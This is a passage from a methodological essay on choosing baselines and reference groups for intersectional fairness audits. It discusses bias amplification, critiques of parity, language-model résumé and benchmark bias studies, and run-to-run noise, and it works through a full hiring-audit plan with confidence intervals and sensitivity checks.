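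The case against a minimum standard is that it can permit large gaps between subgroups. The firm described earlier, which selects 56% of Black women and 90% of white men, would pass a minimum of 55%. A defender of sufficiency has to say that 56% is enough, which is hard to believe about a job that people compete for. The idea of enough makes more sense for face recognition. A program that is 99.5% accurate for one subgroup and 99.9% accurate for another may serve both well, and lowering the second figure would help nobody. Even then, a large gap above the minimum is a reason to check whether the program could do better for the subgroup with lower accuracy.

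### Existing practice

A third possibility is to compare a system with the disparity that already exists. Foulds and colleagues define bias amplification as:

bias amplification = ε of the system − ε of the data

In the hiring example, the largest ratio in the firm's past decisions is 2, and ε is 0.69. Suppose the firm trains a tool on those decisions, and the tool selects 60% of white women and 20% of Black women, with the other two rates unchanged. The largest ratio rises by half, to 3, and ε rises to 1.10, so the bias amplification is 0.41. A tool that copied the recruiters' decisions exactly would score zero, and one that reduced the ratio would score below zero.

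Foulds and colleagues calculated this for models trained on the Adult data:

| | ε | Ratio of most to least favoured subgroup | Bias amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | 1.905 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary model | 2.115 | 8.3 | +0.210 | 83.9% |
| Model trained for differential fairness | 1.602 | 5.0 | −0.303 | 81.1% |

The last model passes easily if the baseline is existing practice, but it gives one subgroup a particular outcome five times as often as another subgroup.

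The main objection is that this baseline treats past injustice as neutral. A tool that selects Black women at half the rate of white women has no bias amplification if the recruiters did the same. Foulds and colleagues raise this objection themselves, describing bias amplification as more politically conservative than differential fairness because it counts a system as biased only if its disparities are worse than society's. In their example of college admissions, the grades used to train a model may already reflect chronic stress, discrimination and poor access to health care.

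One defence of bias amplification is that it measures only the unfairness a system adds. A hospital's software supplier didn't cause unequal access to doctors, but it is responsible if its software makes the effects worse. When nobody knows how much of the original disparity comes from oppression, Foulds and colleagues suggest informally treating bias amplification as a lower bound on unfairness and the system's full ε as the upper bound. This is a sensible reason to publish both figures, but a lower bound of zero doesn't show that a system is fair.

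Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, treat the order of subgroups in the data as a hierarchy that a model should avoid repeating. They rank the subgroups once by their share of positive labels in the data and once by the model's true positive rate, then compare the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. A high correlation means that the model tends to have higher true positive rates for subgroups with a larger share of positive labels.

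One study tested an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods on US census data from California. In a test with four subgroups defined by race and sex, the ordinary network's largest gap in true positive rates was 13.9 percentage points. A reweighting method reduced the gap to 2.8 points, but the subgroup with the most positive labels still had a higher true positive rate than the one with the fewest, as it did under every method. In a test with many more subgroups, the ranking of subgroups by positive labels correlated significantly with their ranking by true positive rate for five of the six models. The method from Kearns and colleagues had the smallest gap, while the reweighting method did best on rank correlation.

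Wang and colleagues care about the order of subgroups because small disadvantages add up if every system disadvantages the same subgroup. However, rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps. Four true positive rates of 80.0%, 80.1%, 80.2% and 80.3% would have a correlation of 1 if they followed the order in the data. Rates of 50%, 90%, 60% and 80% for the same subgroups would score 0.33, despite a gap of 40 points. With only four subgroups, a perfect match also happens by chance one time in 24. The correlation is therefore useful only as a supplement to the gaps.

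### Human decision-makers and earlier systems

The same subtraction works for any two ways of making decisions, so an evaluator can compare a new tool with the recruiters it would replace, or with last year's version. If ε is 0.69 for the recruiters and 0.41 for the tool, the tool reduces the largest ratio from 2 to 1.5. This comparison is often the most relevant one for a firm choosing between the two, because neither is perfectly fair.

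Both processes have to assess the same applicants. If the recruiters' figures come from last year and the tool's from this year, a change in who applied could explain the difference. The firm could avoid this by running the tool alongside the recruiters for a few months without acting on its results.

The evaluator also has to compare the subgroups' rates, because ε doesn't show which group has the higher rate. If the tool swapped the rates for Black women and Black men, the bias amplification would be zero.

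A tool that improves on human recruiters may still need improvement. If hundreds of firms used one tool in place of recruiters whose prejudices differed, the same applicants might lose out at every firm. Comparing the tool with the recruiters at a single firm wouldn't reveal that.

### Kong's case against parity

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong rejects the idea that fairness between subgroups is mainly a matter of equal rates, for three reasons.

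Kong's first objection is that parity concerns intersecting attributes, such as race and sex, while intersectionality is about intersecting systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism. Face recognition programs failed on Black women partly because datasets contained few of their faces, a shortage that stemmed from the make-up of the technology industry and the working conditions of the people who collect images. Equalising error rates leaves those causes in place. The objection is right that error rates can't explain the failure, but auditors used them to discover it. Kong accepts that parity across subgroups is a step forward, so the dispute is about whether it is enough.

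Kong's second objection is a dilemma about which subgroups to include. If evaluators include every attribute that might matter, 30 attributes with two values each produce more than a billion subgroups. If they include fewer, their choice is arbitrary. A summary of research on intersectional fairness from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute raises a similar concern about using computational methods to limit the subgroups. Evaluators could use only the attributes that the law protects, but Kong replies that the law has often been late to protect people, as with sexual orientation. Some groups are also missing from the data. If an airport body scanner offers only "male" and "female", evaluators can't calculate a false alarm rate for nonbinary people from its data.

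The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a choice of attributes can be open to dispute without being arbitrary. An evaluator can include race and sex because of a documented history of exclusion, leave out the location of an applicant's university, and add it later if someone shows that it matters. Kong's argument still supports Gohar and Cheng's objection to excluding groups for being small.

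The third objection bears most directly on the baseline. Kong imagines a philosophy department with 30 white male applicants and three Black female applicants. Admitting a third of each group would bring in ten white men and one Black woman. In one survey, Black people earned only 1.1% of US philosophy doctorates but 8.8% of all doctorates, so equal admission rates would reproduce the shortage of Black people in philosophy. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the Black women.

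Some work in economics supports the view that equal selection rates can give a protected group too little. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) derives selection policies from social welfare formulas that give extra weight to fairness. Under proportional fairness, the most widely defended of these formulas, the best policy often selects the protected group at a higher rate than everyone else. The result depends on how much each group gains from being selected, which an evaluator would have to estimate.

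But a baseline of unequal rates is difficult to specify and may be unlawful. Kong gives no formula for how much higher the rate should be, and under the Office of Legal Counsel opinion discussed earlier, adjusting results by race is itself discrimination. The numbers in the example are also too small for any rate to mean much. If each of the three Black women had a one-third chance of admission, the department would still have a 30% chance of admitting none of them.

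Kong distinguishes weak fairness, removing bias from an algorithm, from strong fairness, using algorithms to challenge oppression. For a tool that predicts reoffending, a developer aiming for weak fairness might equalise false positive rates. A developer aiming for strong fairness would first ask whether the tool should help to keep people in prison or to find them housing and treatment. Kong expects the objection that this is not computer scientists' job, and answers that they should share the work with affected communities and other disciplines. Himmelreich and colleagues also accept that fairness probably requires more than estimating a model's properties.

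An auditor can act on part of this criticism without settling the rest. In the philosophy example, the admission rates are equal, but only three of the 33 applicants are Black women. Publishing that share next to the rates would lead readers to ask why so few Black women apply, which comparing admission rates cannot explain.

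## What should a language model's answers be compared with?

The hiring example has a population rate of 49% because only 100 of the firm's 1,000 applicants were Black women. A test of a language model has no real applicants, so the overall rate depends on how many prompts the evaluator writes about each group. Suppose a language model screened résumés and selected the four subgroups at the same rates as the firm. If the evaluator wrote 250 résumés for each subgroup, the overall selection rate would be 45%. If 700 of the 1,000 résumés came from Black women and 100 from each other subgroup, it would be 36%.

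An invented test population can differ greatly from a real one. In an early test at the AI company Anthropic, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 questions about decisions such as granting a loan or a visa, with blanks for the person's age, gender and race. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. A third of the people in these prompts are non-binary, and one in nine is 100 years old. Equal group sizes let the evaluator measure every group equally well, but the average over these prompts is not the rate for a real population.

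Unlike the hiring table, written prompts let the evaluator change a person's race or sex and nothing else, so differences in qualifications can't explain a gap. The evaluator can also write as many prompts about a rare subgroup as about a common one.

Evaluators have compared a model's answers with its answers to the same prompt with no identity mentioned, its answers for one chosen identity, the average over all identities, or its answers to a prompt with one fewer attribute. Real-world statistics could also serve as a baseline. The experiments below do not cover the newest models, so they are better evidence about baselines than about current systems.

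### The same prompt with no identity

An evaluator who removes the identity from a prompt assumes that identity then has no effect on the model's answer. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, used this baseline to test 13 versions of eight chatbots. Webster wrote three fictitious résumés, for a strong, a moderate and a weak candidate. The chatbots scored each résumé from 1 to 100 under 18 different names that suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and in a control version with "Name Redacted" in place of the name.

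The weak candidate was a call-centre manager applying to run a fraud division. The fast version of Google's Gemini gave this résumé a lower score with any kind of name than without one. The first column of figures shows the published differences in points, and the other two follow by subtraction:

| Name suggests | From the redacted résumé | From white men | From the average of the six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
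| White woman | −8.3 | +13.1 | +10.1 |
| Hispanic man | −17.1 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Black man | −18.8 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| Black woman | −20.8 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| White man | −21.4 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Hispanic woman | −23.8 | −2.4 | −5.4 |

Webster concludes that the model penalised all six groups. Compared with white men, however, four of the other five groups scored higher. When Anthropic's Claude scored the moderate candidate's application for a job in human resources, all six groups instead scored 3.5 to 4.4 points above the redacted résumé, which Webster reports as a reward for having a name. But no two groups were more than 0.9 points apart, so an evaluator who used white men as the baseline would have found almost no difference.

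A prompt with no identity may not be neutral. Real résumés have names, so a visible "Name Redacted" might suggest blind recruitment or a fairness test. Webster suggests that the presence of a name lowered Gemini's scores, but the redaction could equally have raised them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A model might also fill in a default identity. If it treated an unnamed executive as a white man, the evaluator would be using white men as the reference without knowing it. This can't fully explain Gemini's scores, because the redacted résumé scored 21 points above the white men's.

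The two prompts may also differ in more than identity. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas, first with no demographic information. The labelled version also listed four people with their gender and race, and asked what to do if a particular one of them were the person in the dilemma. The researchers counted how often this turned an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and subtracted how often it did the reverse. These are the averages in percentage points, without one model that mostly failed to give a usable answer:

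| Group (the study's categories) | From the prompt with no identity | From white people | From the average of the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +3.9 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| White | +2.8 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Black | +1.9 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −2.9 | −2.2 |

Black and Muslim people look slightly favoured in the first column and slightly disfavoured in the second. The gaps between them and white people are too small to rely on, since a single model's figure for one group has a standard error of about 4 points, but the example shows how changing the reference can reverse the main finding. The list of four people appears in every labelled prompt and might itself have shifted the decisions, which would distort comparisons with the unlabelled prompt but not comparisons between groups.

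Stating an identity outright can also affect the answer. When the models had to infer each person's race and gender from a logic puzzle, decisions against the person became 4.4 points more common, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Shafiei and colleagues argue that models behave more fairly when a prompt resembles a fairness test. But for the smaller models, they found that the effort of solving a puzzle explained most of the change.

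Changing the reference sometimes alters only the size of a gap. *FAIRE* (2025) altered résumés to suggest a candidate's race and compared their scores with those of the original résumés. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored every race below the original, by 0.07 for white candidates, 0.11 for Asian candidates and 0.14 for Native American candidates. Typical scores were a little above 4. If white candidates are the reference instead, the gaps shrink to 0.04 for Asian candidates and 0.07 for Native American candidates.

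Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Influences*, used a no-identity baseline for personas, roles that a prompt tells the model to play. They asked five models the same five questions, such as what makes someone suitable for a leadership role, first without a persona and then with each of six personas. They scored how strongly the answers linked social groups with stereotyped attributes, and subtracted the score without a persona from the score with one. Their material also includes 160 sentences about intersectional groups and 100 neutral sentences as controls.

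In every model, the three personas that the researchers class as marginalised averaged below the no-persona score, and the three they class as advantaged averaged above it. For GPT-4o, the averages ran from −0.135 for a disabled Black woman in corporate America to +0.163 for a conservative immigrant father. Measuring from the average of the six personas rather than from the no-persona score would leave every sign unchanged, because that average is close to zero in all five models. The signs are hard to interpret because the paper describes positive scores as stereotypical in one place and anti-stereotypical in another.

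### One chosen identity

An evaluator can swap one identity for another and compare the answers, which avoids using an unlabelled prompt as the baseline. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared male and female versions of the same application across 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to the male version 1.92 percentage points more often than to the female version, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.71 to 2.13. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

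With two identities, changing the reference only reverses the sign of the gap. Comparing them can't establish whether GPT-3.5-turbo favored men or disfavored women, but an employer who wants equal treatment has to close the gap either way. The average also hides that some pairs favored the man and others the woman. Of about 48,000 pairs, a total inferred from the published figures, only the man got a yes in 1,750 and only the woman did in 827.

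With more identities, evaluators have to choose the reference. Tamkin and colleagues compared everyone with a 60-year-old white man. They chose white and male because those groups have historically been privileged, but they chose 60 for convenience, because it is the average of their nine ages and they entered age in their statistical model as the difference from that average. Claude 2.0 gave more favourable answers about women, non-binary people and non-white people than about this reference person, and less favourable answers about people over 60.

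A different reference would change which groups appear advantaged or disadvantaged, but not their order. If the reference were a 20-year-old, everyone older would appear to be at a disadvantage, because the statistical model treats the effect of age as a straight line. The paper gives the scores only in charts, so readers can't recalculate them exactly for another reference. Changing the reference also wouldn't reveal interactions between age, gender and race, because the statistical model only adds their separate effects. A penalty specific to Black women would therefore not appear as specific to them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding interaction terms.

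They also tried names instead of explicit labels and found smaller effects of race and of being non-binary, possibly because the names were weak signals. Readers recognised every name meant to sound white or Asian, but only 58% of those meant to sound Black. An evaluator who swaps names may therefore underestimate a gap, and may do so more for some groups than for others.

Using the average of all the identities as the baseline avoids singling one out, but the average depends on which identities are included. If Shafiei and colleagues had left out Hispanic people, their average would have risen from 2.1 to 2.7 points. Muslims would have gone from just above average to half a point below it, with no change in any model's decisions about them.

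### Adding a second attribute

Some evaluators start from a prompt that states one attribute, such as gender, and add another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built 479,066 such prompts from existing fairness tests and tested ten models on them. They add the same word to everyone in a prompt, so "a man and a woman" might become "an Asian man and an Asian woman", and the correct answer stays the same. They say this tests how sensitive a model is to the added attribute and does not represent how identities combine in the real population.

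In one task, the model decides whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. Its F1 score combines the share of stereotypes it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.471 on sentences about gender. Adding "White" lowered the score by 0.118, to 0.353, and adding "Black" raised it by 0.170, to 0.641. The score with "Black" was 0.288 higher than the score with "White". The higher score means that the model recognised stereotypes better when the people were Black, not that it treated Black people better.

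For Llama 3.1 8B, the sign of the difference depends on the reference. Adding "Black" raised the model's score by 0.059 and adding "White" raised it by 0.072, so the "Black" version is better than the original but worse than the "White" version.

The reversal is more common in a second task, where the model continues a stereotyped passage and another model, GPT-5.2, rates the bias of the result from 0 to 100. Adding "White" to prompts about gender raised the bias score for all ten models. Adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four, but the "Black" version scored lower than the "White" version for all ten. For the six models whose scores rose, an evaluator could report that mentioning Black people made the text more biased than the prompt without a race term did, or less biased than the "White" version did.

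Here, too, comparing the "Black" and "White" versions directly is more dependable than comparing either with the original prompt. Human raters gave the "Black" version a lower bias score than the "White" version for all ten models, as GPT-5.2 did. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the same texts, adding "Black" to the original prompt lowered the bias score for all six models whose results the paper lists, while GPT-5.2's ratings had shown a rise for four of them. The original prompt states a gender but no race, so it has the same weakness as a prompt that states no identity.

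### Questions with a correct answer

If a test's questions have correct answers, those answers provide a fixed standard that needs no reference group and doesn't depend on the mix of groups. One item in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes security staff talking to a taxi driver called Jesus Vazquez and a dentist called Gary Walsh, and asks who was not involved in theft. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* tested six models on such questions. On the questions that combine race and gender, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer 24% of the time and the other five at least 99% of the time.

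The mix also affects the results of the two subgroup metrics the study applied. The weighted gap from Kearns and colleagues compares each subgroup's rate with the overall rate. On race and gender questions that contain the answer, it was between 0.00 and 0.02 for every model. The ε of Foulds and colleagues compares every pair of subgroups. It was 2.37 for Llama 3, meaning that one subgroup got a particular outcome almost eleven times as often as another. For the other five models it was infinite, because at least one subgroup got no favourable answers.

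The small weighted gaps are weak evidence that the model treats all subgroups alike. The benchmark lists 15 labels for race or ethnicity and two genders, which combine to make 30 subgroups. If all 30 were the same size, the weighted gap could never exceed 0.032, however badly the model treated one of them.

The pairwise comparison has the opposite fault, in that a few answers can change it too much. On the questions without enough information, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both had an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but a handful of answers out of 2,616 gave GPT-4o an infinite ε, the worst possible score, while Claude's was zero, the best possible.

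When questions have correct answers, evaluators can also compare a model's accuracy on questions whose answer fits a stereotype with its accuracy on questions whose answer contradicts one. On questions about race and social class that contained the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 67% when it didn't. On questions about race and gender, it was more accurate when the answer contradicted the stereotype (97%) than when it fitted (90%). The overall accuracy for each set of questions would not show these differences.

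### Real-world statistics

An evaluator could also compare a model's output with figures about real people. If a model wrote 100 stories about nurses, the evaluator could compare the share of men in them with the share of men in the nursing workforce. This assumes that the output should resemble the world as it is, so it has the same weakness as treating existing practice as fair. Webster describes an earlier audit in which models steered men towards practical and investigative jobs and women towards social ones. Some of that steering might count as accurate if it were measured against labour statistics.

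Statistics can also help explain a bias without setting a target. In an exploratory analysis, Webster found that gender bias was larger in jobs that the models estimated had more women. Because the same models produced both the estimates and the scores, Webster suggests using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures as an independent reference.

Real-world figures are a suitable baseline for outputs that describe a population, such as an estimate of how many nurses are men, but not for decisions about one person. In the BBQ question about theft, even perfect crime statistics for taxi drivers and dentists would not show what either man did.

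Intersectional statistics are also harder to find than figures for single attributes. If 40% of the workers in an occupation are women and 20% are Black, Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of the workers. Multiplying the two shares gives 8%, which is right only if race and sex are unrelated in that occupation. The evaluator must also choose which country and year the statistics come from, even though a chatbot may have users in many countries.

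### Variation between runs

A language model can score the same prompt differently each time, so any comparison between identities contains at least this much noise. Suppose repeated scores for one résumé have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the evaluator collects nine scores for each of six identities. Each average then has a standard deviation of 6/√9 = 2 points. Even if identity had no effect, the largest gap between two of the six averages would typically be about 2.5 of these standard deviations, or 5 points.

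The noise differs greatly between models. Some chatbots in Webster's test gave the weak candidate's redacted résumé almost identical scores every time, while the scores from Gemini's slower version had a standard deviation of 29.5% of their mean. Its scores for the weak résumé also shifted by 9.1 points over three rounds of testing. Webster ran every name in every round, so the shift affected all the groups. An evaluator who compared named résumés from one round with redacted ones from another could have mistaken the shift for a penalty for the names.

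*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* asked each of six models 448 of its questions 20 times. On average, 99.7% of Gemma 3's answers matched its most common answer to the same question, compared with 73% for Llama 3. The study also counted the questions that drew at least one wrong, stereotyped answer in 20 runs. It included 112 negative questions, such as who was trying to buy drugs, that didn't come with enough information to answer them. Llama 3 gave at least one stereotyped answer to all 112, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 to none. These counts depend on the number of runs. A model with a 5% chance of giving a stereotyped answer each time would give at least one in 20 runs on about 64% of questions.

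A published figure for variation may not measure differences between runs. Arimanda and colleagues define "volatility" as the spread of scores over repeated answers to one question, but the values they publish match the spread across their five questions. For instance, GPT-4o's volatility of 0.053 for the disabled Black woman persona is the standard deviation of its five question scores. It measures how much the persona's effect varies from question to question, so an evaluator can't use it as the noise level for repeated runs.

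Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt once, on a setting that removes most of the randomness, but an irrelevant change of wording can still alter an answer. They therefore also tested five models with "standing" in place of "White" or "Black", in a task where the model picks the less biased option. On average, "standing" changed the F1 score by −0.008, "White" by +0.025 and "Black" by +0.102, so an extra word alone didn't seem to explain the effect of race.

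The idea is worth copying, but these figures conflict with the paper's main results for the same task. "Black" raised GPT-5-mini's score by 0.201 in this check but by only 0.004 in the main results, where the score started at 0.988 and so couldn't have risen by 0.2. The check must have used different prompts or a different scoring method, so it can't confirm the main results.

Repeating a prompt reduces the noise in its results but doesn't make the prompt representative. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. An evaluator who wants a conclusion about hiring in general therefore needs many different résumés and jobs, as well as repeated runs.

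A model whose scores hardly vary can also look fair without being so. In Webster's test, Grok 3 gave all six groups the same average score as the redacted résumé for two of the three candidates. But when Webster submitted all three résumés for the human resources job, Grok gave the human resources manager 92, the call-centre manager 92 and the finance manager 89, while ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24. Swapping résumés as well as names lets an evaluator check whether a model's scores change when the qualifications do.

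## How can an evaluator construct a baseline and defend it?

Every baseline has a serious fault in some setting, so an evaluator can't defend one by showing that it is correct. A better defence is that the evaluator chose it for a stated reason, before knowing whom it would favour, and then checked whether another choice would change the conclusions. This takes seven steps:

1. State the decision that the audit will inform.
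2. Choose the subgroups and the base metric with affected people and domain experts.
3. Pick a main reference point before seeing the results, and write down why.
4. Set a chance baseline.
5. Choose a reference score that separates large gaps from small ones.
6. Recompute the gaps from the other defensible reference points.
7. Report which conclusions survive.

Jafta and colleagues propose a similar protocol for decisions that depend on where people live. It separates value judgements, which a regulator makes with experts and affected people, from calculations, which the auditor makes. They want the judgements recorded in a time-stamped plan, like a clinical trial's, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to get a preferred verdict. One such judgement is how fine a geographical pattern in the outcomes counts as legitimate. In simulations of equally unfair systems, the audit detected 46.6%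 at one setting and 14.6% at a finer one, so an auditor who chose the setting afterwards could strongly influence the verdict.

### Writing the plan

Suppose the firm in the hiring example is deciding whether to review its selection process before the next round. The decision concerns future applicants, so the auditor needs a chance baseline. If the firm instead wanted to compensate the women it had already rejected, the auditor wouldn't need one.

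The auditor then meets recruiters, employment lawyers and groups that represent applicants to agree on which applicants are comparable. Jafta and colleagues give the example of location, which is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance but not in a credit score that penalises people for living in a poor neighbourhood. In hiring, the equivalent factor is often the job, since pooling office and warehouse applicants can create or hide a gap. This example assumes that all 1,000 people applied for the same job. The selection rate is the only base metric the auditor can calculate from the firm's records.

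The plan should also state the smallest subgroup the auditor will analyse. There is no agreed minimum. Souligne and Subbian left out groups of fewer than 20 people in their glaucoma audit. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) sets the minimum at 25, and *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how language models treat invented people, sets it at 50. A subgroup of 30 would be included in the first two audits but left out of the third. It is safer to publish the count and rate for every subgroup, and to apply the minimum only when identifying the best-off group.

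### Where the published guidelines disagree

Johfre and Freese offer a decision tree for choosing a reference group. The analyst asks five questions in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Is one group a natural starting point, like the control group in an experiment? If so, use it.
2. Do the other categories all branch off from one, as "divorced" and "widowed" do from "married"? Use that one.
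3. Do the categories measure a quantity, such as age? Use the lowest.
4. Is one category defined by the absence of another, such as "not married"? Use the absence.
5. If none of these applies, use the group with the lowest predicted value.

Race and sex fall under the last question, but the tree covers one attribute at a time. If the auditor applies it to race and sex separately, the reference groups are Black applicants and men, since the firm selects 46.7% of men and 52.5% of women. Combining these gives Black men, although Black women have the lowest rate. To get Black women as the reference group, the auditor has to treat the four subgroups as categories of a single variable.

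SHADAC gives health agencies four options for a baseline: the best-off group, the most socially advantaged group, the population average and a target. It considers none of them best in general, and asks agencies to choose through a documented process, preferably with the people affected. Monnier and colleagues don't use a single reference group, and choose the summary score based on which pattern of disparity would be worst.

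| | Johfre and Freese | SHADAC | Monnier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Readable regression tables | Tracking health equity | One score for comparing models |
| Reference point in the hiring example | Black women | White women, white men, 49% or a target | Every other subgroup, or the mean |
| Dominant group | Avoid, unless theory requires it | An option, with warnings | Not used |
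| Fixed standard | Not considered | An option | Not used |
| Must the evaluator see the rates first? | Yes, for race and sex | Only to identify the best-off group | No |

Some of the disagreement comes from different purposes. Johfre and Freese want positive numbers that are easy to read, which for race and sex means looking at the results before choosing the reference category. An auditor can still follow their advice on presentation by setting the reference point for the verdict in the audit plan, then deciding how to lay out the table after seeing the results.

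The disagreement about fixed standards is more substantial. Monnier and colleagues study gaps between subgroups rather than absolute rates, so a firm that selected 5% of every subgroup would get a perfect score. A fixed standard would expose that firm's low rates. But a standard for a firm with a limited number of places would need a justification, and nobody has given one.

The advice from Monnier and colleagues on summary scores also needs checking before use. To discourage patterns that isolate one subgroup, they suggest either the share of pairs that are far apart or the largest distance from the mean. In the earlier table of invented patterns, the largest distance from the unweighted mean penalises the isolated subgroup more than the two blocks, but the share of pairs more than 60 points apart penalises it less. An evaluator can run a candidate score on a few invented patterns like these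 to see which it penalises most. With only four subgroups, the firm can publish all the rates instead of a summary score.

### Picking the main reference point

For this audit, the population rate is the most defensible main reference point. The firm could select 49% of every subgroup without adding places, but it would need more places to match white women's 60% rate across all subgroups. Using the population rate also avoids treating any one group as the norm. The plan includes two alternatives: white men, because readers will ask about them, and the best-off group, because the four-fifths rule and New York's Local Law 144 both use it.

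*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues against using an average as the baseline. Its method replaces the details in an application that reveal a protected attribute with those of the advantaged group, and measures how much the applicant's score changes. The paper is mistaken in claiming that, with an average as the baseline, the score could change even if the system ignored those details, because a system that ignores a detail gives the same score whatever the auditor puts there. A better argument is that people can understand the question "Would she have got the job if she were a white man?", whereas nobody has an average race and sex. That is a good reason to use a real group when editing individual applications, but it matters less when comparing selection rates.

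An auditor who has already seen the rates can't choose a baseline blind to the results. Someone who knows the audit's purpose but not its results could choose instead, or the auditor could give all the defensible baselines equal prominence.

### Setting the chance baseline and the reference score

The auditor plans to calculate a 95% confidence interval for every gap, and to shuffle the race and sex labels repeatedly to see how large the worst gap would be by chance. In the hiring example, the worst gap after shuffling averages about 7 points and exceeds 14 points in fewer than 5% of shuffles.

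An audit with many subgroups also needs a rule for limiting false alarms. *LLM GerryMandering* examines 738 combinations of attributes among 10,000 invented people. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 37 false alarms if the model treated everyone alike, so the audit limits the chance of even one. This is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows a small share of the flagged subgroups to be false alarms. The stricter rule is better when each flag will be treated as an accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate further. The choice hardly matters with four subgroups, and in the hiring example both rules flag every subgroup except white men.

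Besides the chance baseline, the audit uses a prediction of each combination's result if the attributes didn't interact. The combinations it flags depend on the baseline, so a plan should state whether the evaluator is looking for any disadvantage or only for interactions.

The firm sets its reference score at 5 points either side of the population rate, on the ground that it would want to explain a surplus or shortfall of more than five people per 100 applicants. This number is a judgement, and the firm should publish it as one. The auditor applies it to the whole confidence interval:

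- If the whole interval is more than 5 points from zero, the gap is large.
- If the whole interval is within 5 points of zero, the gap is small.
- Otherwise the audit doesn't settle the size of the gap.

Borrowing the reference score from another audit would be risky. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities in which they knew whether the decisions were fair, and chose a threshold that flagged 5% of one set of fair cities. The same threshold flagged up to 21% of fair cities where outcomes clustered geographically for harmless reasons. In one fair city the system scored 0.0468, which is above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but ordinary for a fair system there. An unfair system in another city scored 0.0405 and passed, although fair systems in that city rarely score above 0.0396.

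Calibrating the threshold on each city's own population reduced the false alarm rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%. However, the version of this audit that an auditor could run in practice detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness. The simulations concern geography, but a firm faces a similar problem with any limit on the worst gap, because the gap expected by chance depends on the number and size of the subgroups.

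The completed plan fits in a short table:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to review the selection process before the next round |
| Subgroups | Race and sex combined, all four reported |
| Base metric | Selection rate among applicants for the same job |
| Main reference point | Population rate, which the firm could offer everyone with the places it has |
| Other reference points | White men; the best-off group |
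| Chance baseline | 95% intervals for the gaps; shuffled labels for the worst gap |
| Reference score | 5 points |

### The completed audit

The auditor now opens the data. The gaps below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subgroup | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Gap from population rate (49%) | Gap from white men (50%) | Gap from best-off group (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
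| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% (45 to 55) | +1 (−3 to +5) | 0 | −10 (−17 to −3) |
| White women | 300 | 180 | 60% (54 to 66) | +11 (+6 to +16) | +10 (+3 to +17) | 0 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% (33 to 47) | −9 (−15 to −3) | −10 (−18 to −2) | −20 (−29 to −11) |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% (21 to 39) | −19 (−28 to −10) | −20 (−30 to −10) | −30 (−41 to −19) |

Two more figures belong on the same page. The worst gap is 30 points, compared with about 7 from luck alone. The interaction, measured from white men, is −20 points (−33 to −7). (The intervals in the last column are slightly too optimistic, because the auditor used the same data to find the best-off group, which may have been lucky as well as favoured.)

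The auditor then checks each conclusion against all three reference points:

| Conclusion | Population rate | White men | Best-off group | Does it hold throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women are behind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black women are behind by more than 5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black men are behind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black men are behind by more than 5 points | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes | No |
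| White men are behind | No | No, by definition | Yes | No |
| White women are ahead | Yes | Yes | Level, by definition | No, but they are never behind |

The finding about Black women is the strongest because it holds against every reference point, chance can't easily explain it, and it exceeds the firm's tolerance. A manager who dislikes the population rate as a baseline therefore has no reason to reject it. The finding would be less secure if the firm had tolerated 10 points. The gap from the population rate would still count as large, since its interval ends at −10.4, but the gap from white men would not, since its interval ends at −9.8.

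White men are close to the population rate but 10 points behind white women, so whether they count as advantaged or disadvantaged depends on the baseline. The auditor should report both comparisons and name the baseline when using either label.

Black women are 10 points behind Black men whichever reference point the auditor uses, but the interval for this difference runs from −21 to +1, so chance could explain it. Changing the reference point can't reveal this, so the plan also needs a chance baseline. The evidence for the interaction is stronger because its whole interval is below zero.

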